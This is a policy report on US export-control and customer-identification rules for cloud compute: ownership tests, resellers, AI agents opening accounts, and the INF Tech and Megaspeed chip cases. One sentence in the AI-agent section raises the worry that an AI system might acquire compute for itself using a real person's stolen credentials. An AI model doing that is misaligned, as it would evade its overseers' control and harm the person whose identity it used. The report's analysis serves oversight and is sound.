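The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 identification proposal defined a customer's beneficial owners as individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or have "substantial control" over it. The percentage is fairly easy to apply, and at most four people can each own that much. Substantial control is harder to define, and the bureau asked the public for help. *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the meaning of substantial control as one of the proposal's main ambiguities, along with whether the 25% threshold is appropriate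 and feasible. The Treasury already had a definition for its own register of company owners. It covers senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove them or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. Under that definition, a hired chief executive is a beneficial owner even without owning shares.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions of the Entity List, a government blacklist, to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed parties are added together, according to a Federal Register notice of November 2025. A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would therefore fall under the rule.

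Before this rule, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could buy through a new foreign subsidiary until the bureau listed that too. The rule closes this gap by making exporters find out who owns their customers, and exporters are liable even for innocent mistakes. An exporter that can't establish the ownership percentage must resolve the doubt, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip makers, estimated that the rule would add thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of companies to the more than 3,000 on the Entity List.

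The 50% test is based only on ownership. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports the bureau's guidance that the rule does not cover a company if listed parties control it but own less than half of it. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a red flag, which means the exporter has to look further before selling.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but in November the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year during a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will come back into force unless the bureau acts again. The rule governs exports of goods, so for cloud customers its 50% test is mainly a model that a future rule could copy.

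The headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its head office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, it dates from November 2023, when the bureau began to require a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, even if the companies were located elsewhere. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 chip rule, which had absorbed the test, and exporters were unsure whether the test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance in which the bureau confirmed that it did, for every destination outside the United States. The rule of November 2026 extends the test from companies that buy chips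 to companies that rent time on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a much broader phrase for the due diligence in the November rule: "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the same countries. The phrase sets no minimum share. It also depends on where the owner is, so it seems to include a Canadian living in Shenzhen but not a Chinese citizen living in Vancouver. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on the headquarters test and the 12,000,000 TPP limit, not on finding such an owner.

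### The Delaware company under each test

The resident's share of the Delaware company is the product of the two stakes:

60% × 40% = 24%

Multiplying the two stakes gives the resident 24% of the Delaware company, just below the 25% line and well below the 50% line. But multiplication measures the resident's share of the profits, not the votes. With 60% of the Singapore firm, the resident normally decides how it votes, and so directs the firm's 40% of the votes in the Delaware company. The 2024 definition covers anyone who "owns or controls" 25%, so a provider could reasonably conclude that the resident controls 40% and is a beneficial owner. The definition gives no method for counting stakes through a chain of companies.

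The Treasury's sanctions office, whose 50% test the bureau copied, treats a firm as sanctioned if a sanctioned person owns at least half of it. The office then counts the firm's stakes in other companies in full instead of multiplying the percentages down the chain. The Affiliates Rule presumably works the same way, but the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule has no examples of companies with several tiers of owners.

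The two methods diverge further with each tier. Suppose someone owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of the customer. That person can win ordinary shareholder votes at every level, yet has only about 13% of the customer by multiplication:

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.133

Whether 40% of the votes amounts to control depends on who holds the other 60%. If one American family owns those shares and votes together, the Singapore firm loses every contested vote. If hundreds of small investors own them and cast only half of their votes, the Singapore firm has 40 of every 70 votes cast, or 57%, and chooses the board.

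Some of the answers change when only the Singapore firm's stake in the Delaware company changes. The table assumes that the firm is actually run from Singapore. The 50% test matters only if an owner is on a blacklist, so its column assumes that the resident is on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule is also aimed at foreign companies, so that column is best read as the answer for an otherwise identical company formed in Ireland.

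| Singapore firm's stake | Resident's share by multiplication | 25% ownership test | 50% test, counted tier by tier | Headquarters test | Any ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 42% | 25.2% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 51% | 30.6% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An increase of two percentage points changes the result of the 25% test. Someone who wants to stay hidden can choose a stake just below the threshold as easily as one just above it. A majority stake changes the result of the 50% test only because the method assesses each tier of ownership separately. Multiplying the stakes together would give the resident only 30.6%.

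The result of the headquarters test is the same in each case because the resident is a person and has no headquarters. The resident could own all of both companies, and the Delaware company would still pass as long as the Singapore firm was really run from Singapore. If a Shenzhen company held the 60% instead, it would be the ultimate parent once the Singapore firm had 51% of the Delaware company. At 40%, the result would depend on whether the Singapore firm counted as a parent, which normally requires a majority or actual control.

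The headquarters test can also cover a company whose owners are all outside the listed countries. A German carmaker's subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai is covered, even if every shareholder of the carmaker lives in Germany. That makes sense if the worry is that Chinese authorities could put pressure on the subsidiary, but less sense if the worry is who profits.

The any-ownership test would still identify the resident if they held only one share in a thousand. But the November rule may not apply to this customer, because it covers overseas data centres and the Delaware company might rent its compute in Virginia.

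Counting votes tier by tier is probably a better way to find who can direct a company's computing than multiplying stakes, because an owner with a majority at each tier can tell the company what to run, however small their share of the profits. The EU's money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, uses both methods. It multiplies stakes through a chain to find people with at least 25%, and it also counts people who control a company that itself holds at least 25%. The Shenzhen resident would be a beneficial owner under that regulation.

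### How a provider would find the owners

The cheapest method is to ask the customer. Since 2018, US banks have had to ask most new company customers to name everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who manages it. A bank may rely on the answer unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. The Delaware company could honestly leave out the resident, who has 24%, and name its American chief executive as the manager. It would then pass the bank's ownership check without disclosing any link to Shenzhen.

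A provider could check what a company says about its owners against an official register, but the United States now has almost none of this information. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which expected about 32.6 million companies to file. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of those it had expected to file. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still had to report, but could leave out their American owners.

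Cloud providers could not have used the register anyway. The law opened it mainly to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. Congress could give cloud providers the same access as banks, but that would help little unless American companies had to report again.

Registers abroad are often more useful. Singapore's company registry sells a profile of any local company, including its shareholders, for a few dollars. A provider checking the Delaware company would first have to ask it for a list of shareholders, because Delaware doesn't publish one. If the company answered honestly, the provider could buy the Singapore firm's profile and find the resident with 60%. The search might take half an hour. If the company left out the Singapore firm, the provider would have no reason to buy the profile.

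EU law used to require member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. The EU's Court of Justice struck this down in November 2022 because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy, and several governments closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid links to money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to arrange this. A cloud company worried about cybercrime has a fair claim to access, because the directive also covers the crimes that produce laundered money. A company that only wants to comply with US export rules has a weaker claim. Anyone can still search Britain's register for free.

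Most large exporters rely on commercial databases, which combine registers, company filings and other records. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that vendors use different data and can disagree about who owns a company, so two careful exporters may treat the same customer differently. It also expected the databases to miss many companies that are covered only because several blacklisted owners' stakes add up to 50%. It warned that investigating a company's links to the military might count as espionage in some countries. The association's members would bear the cost of the Affiliates Rule, and it gave no figure for how often vendors disagree. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also acknowledged that the rule might take more time and money than checking names against a list, especially when a company is private.

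### How reliable the declarations are, and what they cost

*Global Shell Games* (2012), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, is the best-known test of how easily people can form anonymous companies. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The study is old, and it measures what firms ask for rather than whether owners lie. But it suggests that a company's registration is weak evidence that anyone has checked who is behind it.

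Britain's register requires companies to name anyone who holds more than 25%, so a company with four equal owners may have nobody to report, although all four would have been beneficial owners under the 2024 US proposal. The government also collected declarations without checking them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, and five people who between them supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. Some of the infants' ages were probably typing errors, and 4,000 is a small part of a register covering millions of companies. But the analysis would not have caught a false declaration that named a plausible adult, so nobody knows the true error rate.

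In November 2025 Britain began to require company owners and directors to prove their identities. That should remove infants from the company register, but it doesn't prove that the person named is the real owner. Someone paid to hold shares for another person can pass the check with a genuine passport.

The cost of identifying a company's owners depends on whether the provider asks the customer or investigates. When FinCEN wrote the rule for banks in 2016, it expected them to open about 8 million company accounts a year and spend an extra 20 to 40 minutes on each. It estimated the total cost at $153 million to $287 million a year, or roughly $19 to $36 an account, which is close to the $39 the Commerce Department later assumed for a cloud check. Most of the bank cost is for handling a form that the customer fills in.

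It would make sense for a provider to ask every company who owns it, but investigate only those that rent a lot of compute or give an odd answer. Suppose that 100,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to companies. Asking them all who owns them would cost between $1.9 million and $3.6 million by FinCEN's figures. Investigating them all would cost $50 million at $500 each, the low end of the range that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted for bank reviews. Investigating only the 500 largest would cost $2.25 million, even at the high end of $4,500 each. Most small shell companies used for phishing would escape investigation, but tracing the owners of a company that spends $5 a month isn't realistic anyway.

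### Control without a large share

Large listed companies often have no shareholder with a 25% stake, so a test based only on ownership at that level would identify nobody. US banks don't have to ask for the owners of companies listed on the main American exchanges, partly because securities law already requires shareholders with more than 5% to disclose their stakes. The any-ownership test is too broad. Someone in Hong Kong almost certainly owns a few shares of every large listed company, so the phrase in the November rule, read literally, covers them all. The bureau is very unlikely to intend this. For listed companies, it could require providers to check only stakes above 5%, using existing disclosures.

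Investment funds separate the people who provide the money from the people who make the decisions. Suppose a venture capital fund owns 30% of a startup. Investors in Shanghai provided 90% of the fund's money and have no say in how it is run. A manager in California provided 2% and decides how the fund votes. Measured by share of profits, the investors have 27% of the startup and the manager has 0.6%, but the manager controls the fund's entire 30% vote. A rule meant to identify who can direct the startup's computing should therefore start with the manager. However, investors who provided nearly all the money may have influence that doesn't appear in voting records, especially if one of them is a government. Funds often promise their investors confidentiality, so a startup may not know who they are.

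The trustee of a trust legally owns the assets and manages them for the beneficiaries, but the person who set up the trust may keep the power to replace the trustee. US banks treat the trustee as the beneficial owner of a trust's 25% stake, so the bank's form may show only a professional trust company's name. The EU regulation requires the names of the person who set up the trust, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anyone appointed to supervise the trustees. The EU's list is more useful for checking cloud customers because it includes the people who can replace the trustee.

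Some companies control others without owning any of their shares. For example, Alibaba's shares trade in New York through a Cayman Islands company that controls parts of its Chinese business through contracts instead of ownership. A lender can have the same kind of power. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a lender with no shares holds a loan that it can convert into 150 new ones at any time. Converting the loan would give the lender 60% of the company, so the founders are unlikely to refuse its requests, but a test based on current shares would not detect this influence.

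The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted the bureau to define "significant minority ownership" by specific signs of influence: board seats, the right to vote other people's shares, special classes of shares, and arrangements between small shareholders to act together. A provider could ask about these on the same form it uses to collect ownership percentages. US export rules also forbid knowingly dealing with a front or shell company that acts for a blacklisted one, regardless of shareholdings. But this rule applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to know about the relationship, which it won't if the contract behind it is well hidden.

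The November rule avoids part of the problem. It counts computing power supplied "to or for" a company headquartered in a listed country, so a data centre that knows a customer is working for a Chinese company must take that into account even if the Chinese company owns no shares in the customer. A provider rarely sees its customers' loan agreements or side contracts, but it does see who pays. Renting 760 AI chips for 90 days costs about $3.3 million at the earlier prices. If a firm in Hong Kong pays that bill for a two-person company in Delaware, the provider has good reason to ask for the contract between them.

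## The account holder and the person who uses the compute

A Hong Kong firm that pays a Delaware company's cloud bill may be hiding behind that company, or it may be a client that agreed to cover its contractor's costs. Tracing the Delaware company's owners won't establish which is true, because ownership records don't show who uses the servers.

### Four roles in one account

The account holder signs the contract, the payer settles the bill, the operator logs in and runs the work, and the beneficiary gets the results. A hobbyist with one server fills all four roles, but in business they can easily belong to four different parties, usually for ordinary reasons.

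| What the account is for | Account holder | Payer | Operator | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's website | Marketing agency | Furniture maker that hired the agency | Freelance developer | Local dealers who receive the orders |
| A bridge simulation | Engineering firm | The firm's parent company | Engineer from an outside contractor | City that ordered the bridge |
| Payroll software | Software company | Startup programme that covers its cloud bill | Outside maintenance firm | Businesses that use the software |

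The end user, meaning whoever directs the compute, could be the freelance developer, the agency or the furniture maker, since the developer follows the agency's instructions and the agency follows the furniture maker's. A provider can look up who signed and who paid, but it has to judge who directs the compute.

Heim and colleagues point to airlines and financial institutions as private companies that already verify identities for governments. An airline checks the passenger, regardless of who bought the ticket, while a bank mainly checks the account holder. Proposals for cloud companies mostly follow the banks' approach. Checking the user at every login, as an airline would, is feasible for a person at a keyboard, but scripts do much of the work in a large account, and they use stored keys that work for anyone who has them.

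### How other people come to use a verified account

A nominee is a person or company that holds an account for somebody else. The nominee's documents are genuine and the contract is valid, so repeating the identity check a year later gives the same result. Only evidence about who gives the instructions or supplies the money would reveal the arrangement. Some nominees are innocent, such as a law firm that opens an account for a client with an unannounced product.

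Logins also get shared and stolen. Several people in a small company may use one login, and the provider's log then can't show which of them did what. When a thief uses a login, the account holder has good reason to help, so a provider that asks the holder to confirm a strange login will often get a true answer, whereas a nominee would just confirm it.

Sometimes a person opens an account with a stolen identity, and the named holder doesn't know it exists. Investigators who trusted the provider's records would start by questioning the victim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have required providers to set up a way to put things right for people whose details a fraudster had used.

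Companies in the same group often share accounts without thinking of it as a transfer. Suppose a joint venture in Singapore holds an account. A Singaporean company owns 70% of the venture and runs it, and a Chinese company owns 30% and supplies the engineers. The venture would pass a test based on where its parent is headquartered, even though the people using the chips work for the Chinese company.

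More thorough checks at the start don't solve this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates enhanced customer checks by chip exporters as medium in effectiveness, and treats them as a pre-sale screen that cannot monitor what happens afterwards. Whether a provider must look further depends on whom the law requires it to identify.

### "Customer"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal defined a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. This is the easiest wording to apply, because the provider already has the contract. The provider would have had to find out who signed and who owned or controlled the signatory. For foreign customers, it would also have recorded payments and logins, but would not have had to verify the payer or the operator. If a company's identity remained in doubt, the provider would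 have looked into the individuals connected with the account, including those who signed for the company.

The rest of the draft is less consistent than the definition. In places it refers to the beneficial owners "of the Account" instead of the beneficial owners of the customer, and the commentary mentions the "actual Account owner", which might include the person behind a nominee. The commentary also exempts accounts opened "by or on behalf of" a US person. On that wording, a Toronto agency could open an account for a Chicago bakery without proving its identity, although the draft regulation treats the agency as a foreign customer.

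The reverse case, in which an American opens an account for a foreign user, matters more. A Chicago agency that opened an account for a Toronto bakery would probably have counted as American, and the provider would not have had to learn about the bakery. One clause exempts only accounts opened "for use by" the American, but the exemption for verified US persons has no such limit.

### "Lessee or sub-lessee"

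President Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, told the Commerce Department to set out how providers should verify any foreign person "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee". A sub-lessee rents from someone who is already renting, so the provider would have to find out whether the account holder rents the machines to others, and to whom. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this mainly by placing duties on resellers.

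The term "sub-lessee" leaves out most of the people in the table. The freelance developer rents nothing, and the businesses that use the payroll software don't rent servers. A person who pays a nominee for access to an account might be a sub-lessee, but the term is harder to apply to a parent company that simply tells its subsidiary what to run.

### "To or for" an entity

The Bureau of Industry and Security used much broader wording in its November 2026 chip rule, which concerns data centres that give "direct or indirect access" to significant compute "to or for" an entity based in China or another listed country. "To" seems to include a company whose staff log in to another company's account, such as the Chinese partner in the joint venture. "For" seems to include a company that never uses the machines itself. If a Dublin studio uses 800 chips to make a film for a client in Shanghai, the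 studio is the data centre's customer and the only lessee, but the data centre may still be supplying compute "for" the Shanghai company.

The data centre therefore has to find out who commissioned the work, and sometimes what the work is. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data centre that relies on this exemption needs to know, at least roughly, what the chips are doing. Its information can also go out of date. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies if a data centre later begins to serve covered companies above the limit, even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale. An account holder could cause this by taking on a new client.

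It is unclear how far "for" extends to software. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the bureau's long-held view that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use software on its US servers, provided they couldn't download it and received no code or licence key. The November rule narrows the bureau's position on remote access but doesn't plainly overturn it. If a company runs an AI writing tool in a Malaysian data centre and sells subscriptions to Chinese firms, the phrase "indirect access" suggests that the data centre should count their use, while the older opinions suggest that using software is different from receiving compute.

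The 2024 proposal had used similar wording. The country bans it allowed would also have covered accounts opened "on behalf of" people in those countries. To enforce such a ban, a provider would have had to find out whom its customers were acting for, even though the proposal only required it to verify the customers' own identities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes an existing control under which Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know that the training will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for, or on behalf of, companies based in embargoed countries.

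The best wording depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to help police trace attackers can name only the customer, since investigators need somebody to question first. If the aim is to keep compute from particular companies, the rule must also name the beneficiary, because those companies could otherwise hire a contractor to rent the compute for them.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

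The provider's own records contain some signs that someone other than the account holder is using the account. Logins may move from Ohio to another continent, or a card from an unknown company may replace the one used for years. In 2024, the bureau tied one such record, the log of foreign customers' access, to "ongoing verification" that the customer still owned or controlled the account.

A provider can also check whether a customer's use of compute fits its business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests asking large customers to declare their line of business, what they intend to run and in which regions. An accredited auditor would then check the answers against company registers, annual reports and financial statements. Unusually heavy use of compute by a biology laboratory, for example, would be a reason to ask questions.

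According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can probably tell from technical records that a large job is training a model, but not what data the customer is using. The provider might therefore notice that a payroll company had begun to train a large model, but not be able to tell whose model it was.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* rates comparing a customer's compute use with its business as low in effectiveness, because a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat the check, for instance by buying a company whose business would explain the heavy use. The paper's ratings are expert judgements rather than test results, so they don't show how often a check would miss a hidden user or accuse an honest customer.

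A hypothetical example shows why the second kind of error matters. A provider has 100,000 company accounts, 50 of which are secretly controlled by someone else. If a change in login location flags 70% of those 50 and 3% of the honest accounts, the provider gets 35 real alarms and about 3,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 87 is correct.

The provider could wait for two signs, such as a new login location and a new payer. If each sign had the same error rates and the two were unrelated, both would appear in about 25 of the hidden cases and 90 honest accounts, so more than one alarm in five would be right. But innocent arrangements tend to produce several signs together. A company that hires a foreign contractor for a client's project may get a new login location and a new payer in the same week. If both signs appeared in 1% of honest accounts, the provider would get about 1,000 false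 alarms and 25 real ones, so only one alarm in 41 would be right. Alarms that are usually wrong may justify questioning the account holder, but not closing the account.

### Whether a provider can know its customers' customers

Providers can reasonably object that they have no contract with the people their customers serve. The payroll company may have 100,000 users, and the provider sees only the company's servers. The company may also have promised its clients confidentiality, and may not want to give a client list to a cloud provider that sells competing software.

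One reply is for the provider's contract to require the account holder to know who uses the account, keep records, and produce them when there is a good reason. The account holder, who deals with the users, then does the checking, and the provider can suspend an account holder who refuses. This works well for an agency with five clients, but it doesn't stop a nominee, who has already agreed to deceive the provider.

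The provider can also ask for an attestation, a signed statement of who the work is for. Lying is easy, as the low rating for declared use suggests. In a 2026 indictment that *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes, US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers in place of ones already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. People prepared to do that would sign a false form. But a false statement gives the provider clear grounds to end the contract, and US export rules forbid misleading the bureau even through another company. An honest contractor who might not think to mention a client in Shanghai will also do so if the form asks. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove details of a job without revealing their data. Such a proof could support a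 statement about what ran but wouldn't show who ordered it.

Asking only about large clients would make the form much shorter. If account holders had to name each client that receives at least 5% of their compute, none would have to name more than 20. The payroll company would probably name nobody. But forty Chinese companies that each used 2% of a 1,000-chip service could together exceed the November limit, and none of them would appear on the form.

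The last reply is to make the provider responsible only for what it knows or has been warned about. US export rules already work this way for exporters, who have to follow up red flags and are not excused if they avoid learning the facts. *Near-Term Verification Methods* gives the example of telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product, which the bureau forbids as "self-blinding". A cloud provider would not have to investigate the payroll company's users, but it could not ignore an email from the company saying that a Chinese laboratory was directing its training runs.

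This reply largely answers the objection for small accounts, where the provider has little reason to look further. For the largest rentals, waiting for a warning sign seems too lenient, because a careful front company will avoid giving one. When a customer is spending millions of dollars, a provider can afford to ask who the work is for and check the answer.

### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, and some agents can run servers. An agent that works inside an existing account resembles the contractor in the table. It uses access that the account holder gave it, and the holder is still the party to identify. Agents like this make some of the warning signs less useful, because they may work all night from a server in another country, as an intruder's script would.

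Whom to identify is less obvious when the agent opens the account. Under the bureau's 2024 definitions, a customer must be an individual or an entity such as a company, partnership or trust, so the program itself could not be one. Under the E-SIGN Act, a US law of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Verification should therefore identify that person or company.

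The provider then needs evidence that the person sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standards that websites already use for logins, so that an agent carries a credential linking it to its user and listing what the user has authorised it to do. A provider could check whether the agent was authorised to rent servers, and how much it could spend. It may be worth recording the agent's developer too, in case the agent malfunctions, but the developer usually doesn't choose the task.

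If the agent can't show that it acts for anyone, the provider has nobody to verify and should refuse the account. That would also address Egan and Heim's worry about an AI system acquiring compute for itself, unless the system had obtained a real person's credentials. The provider would then face the same problem as with any other stolen login.

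## Customers reached through resellers and marketplaces

An account holder may be a business that rents the machines to other people. The provider can then verify its own customer, even checking the owners' passports, and still not know who runs software on its servers. The Chinese state university in example (d) buys compute this way, and Shenzhen University used Amazon's cloud through an intermediary.

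### From the chip to the end user

Suppose an investment fund in Dubai buys 1,000 AI chips from a distributor and installs them in a data centre in Malaysia. A cloud company in Singapore leases the chips, adds software and sells access. A reseller in Hong Kong rents 200 of the chips from the cloud company, and a university rents 50 of those from the reseller. Each business usually knows little about the chain beyond the parties it deals with directly.

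| Business | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Who bought the chips and where they went | Who will rent them |
| Investment fund, which owns the chips | Which cloud company leases them | The cloud company's customers |
| Data-centre operator | Who pays for the space and how much power the machines draw | Who logs in |
| Cloud company | The reseller's name, the hours used, the IP addresses of logins | The university's name |
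| Reseller | The university's name and how it pays | Which researcher uses the chips, or whether the university lets others use them |

When police trace an attack to a server rented through a reseller, the cloud company can give them login times and IP addresses, but only the reseller can tell them whose logins they were. If the reseller is abroad and kept no records, the police can't trace the attack any further.

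Resellers, brokers and marketplaces all connect renters with machines, but they know different things about the renters. A reseller rents compute from a provider and sells it in its own name, so the end user's contract is with the reseller, not the provider. A broker introduces a renter to a provider for a commission, and the two sign a contract, so the provider learns the renter's name. A marketplace is a website where many owners list idle machines and renters choose among them. On Vast.ai, the owners range from data centres to hobbyists with a few graphics cards. Akash, a marketplace that runs on a blockchain, lets renters pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Customers who reserve a cluster through San Francisco Compute can resell the hours they don't need.

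### What the 2024 proposal asked of resellers

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted identity checks to extend beyond the account holder because foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, which makes it hard for investigators to get names through legal process. Its proposal treated resellers differently depending on their nationality.

A US reseller counted as a provider, so it would have had to write its own Customer Identification Program (CIP) and verify its foreign customers, just as Amazon would. It could instead have adopted the CIP of the company it rented from, if that company agreed.

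The bureau had less power over a reseller in Jakarta than over a US provider, so it put the duty on the provider. The provider would have been allowed to deal only with foreign resellers that kept and followed a CIP meeting the same minimum standards. If the Commerce Department asked for a copy of a reseller's CIP, the provider would have had ten calendar days to produce it. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not following its CIP, or evidence of malicious activity, it would have had to report the activity, close the accounts involved and end the relationship within 30 days.

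But a CIP is a written procedure for identifying customers. The department would have received the reseller's procedure within ten days, while the customers' names would have stayed in the reseller's files abroad. The one exception was that resellers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and the US provider would have passed those reports on. The proposal would have made records more likely to exist, but not much easier for American investigators to get.

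It also reached only one foreign reseller down the chain. If the Jakarta reseller sold to another reseller in Manila, it would have had to verify the Manila firm as its customer. But the bureau's commentary describes a foreign reseller as one with an account at a US provider, and the Manila firm would have had no such account. The formal definition is looser and might include the Manila firm, but US companies would have had no contract with that firm that they could threaten to end. Chains of US resellers don't have this gap, because each reseller is a provider with its own duties.

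President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the main legal basis for the duties on foreign resellers. A final rule based on the 2021 order alone might require a reseller in Ohio to verify a customer in Berlin, but let a German reseller sell that customer the same servers without verification. The government could still use the 2021 order's account bans, a blunter tool, against a foreign reseller whose services attackers repeatedly use, or against a whole country with many such resellers. When judging a country, the Secretary must consider whether attackers got American servers through resellers there and whether the United States has a legal assistance treaty with it.

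### Who in the chain should do the checking

The simplest design makes each seller check its own buyer. Sellers already have the buyer's name on a contract and a bill, so this adds little work. But police can trace a customer only if every seller in the chain has kept accurate records. Suppose each seller has a 90% chance of having done so. If the customer bought through one reseller, police starting at the cloud company will find accurate records at both companies 81% of the time (0.9²). With two more resellers in the chain, the figure falls to about 66% (0.9⁴). The real odds are worse, because a customer who wants to hide can look for a careless seller.

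A stricter design makes the first provider answer for the whole chain. A cloud company that pays a fine whenever a reseller fails will choose its resellers carefully. It doesn't have to recheck every customer either, because it can take a sample. Suppose 5% of a reseller's customer files are bad. If the cloud company checks 59 files at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one:

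1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Checking a sample of 59 customers costs about $2,300 per reseller, at the Commerce Department's $39 a check. Sampling is a cheap way to catch a negligent reseller but a poor way to catch a dishonest one. If a reseller has 500 customers and is hiding one, the sample finds that customer only about 12% of the time. The cloud provider also has no contract with anyone below the reseller, so it may not be allowed to see their files. A cautious provider may stop selling to resellers in some countries.

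The last seller could instead report its customers' names up the chain to the cloud provider. Of these designs, only this one lets the provider notice when one customer has split an order among resellers. If a company rents 200 H100 chips from each of four resellers that all rent from the same cloud, the cloud provider needs the names to see that one customer has 800 chips. That total is above the 12,000,000 TPP limit in the November 2026 chip rule. Microsoft's reseller programme already works roughly like this for commercial reasons. Every end customer has its own record in Microsoft's system, and the reseller tells Microsoft who accepted the customer agreement.

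Reporting names fails when a reseller wrongly believes its customer is the end user. The Hong Kong reseller may report a trading company without knowing that the company rents the chips to someone else. Reporting also fails when the reseller lies, since the provider has no other source for the name.

The designs work better together. Each seller could verify its own buyers and require any buyer that resells to do the same, which would close the gap at the Manila firm. The first provider could then sample its resellers' files and ask for customers' names only when a rental exceeds a certain size. A reseller renting out 200 AI chips to one client would have to name that client, but a small reseller with 300 web-hosting customers would not have to hand over its customer list.

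### INF Tech

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 how INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, came to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules kept out of China. Nvidia supplied Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat put them in a Jakarta data centre, and INF Tech rented them.

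A rack of this kind holds 72 chips, each with a TPP of roughly 40,000, so the total is nearly eight times the limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security later set:

32 × 72 × 40,000 ≈ 92,000,000 TPP

INF Tech told the newspaper that it followed US export rules and did no military research. The arrangement seems to have been legal, because the bureau did not yet treat renting compute as an export. Identity checks would probably not have prevented it, because Indosat is a large, real company that would pass any identity check by a chip seller, and nothing suggests that INF Tech rented under a false name.

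The seller would now need a licence for the same sale if it knew that INF Tech would rent the chips, because the location of the end user's headquarters now matters. Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A similar sale to Indosat would now need a licence even if all its customers were Indonesian.

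### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, faces much more serious allegations, most of which remain unproven. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that US officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls.

The US government said little in public about Megaspeed until November 2026. Its investigation began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and officials inspected the company in person with Singapore law enforcement in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

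Megaspeed responded that it took export laws seriously and had cooperated with the inspections. It hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also told reporters it welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

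On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American chips (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba.

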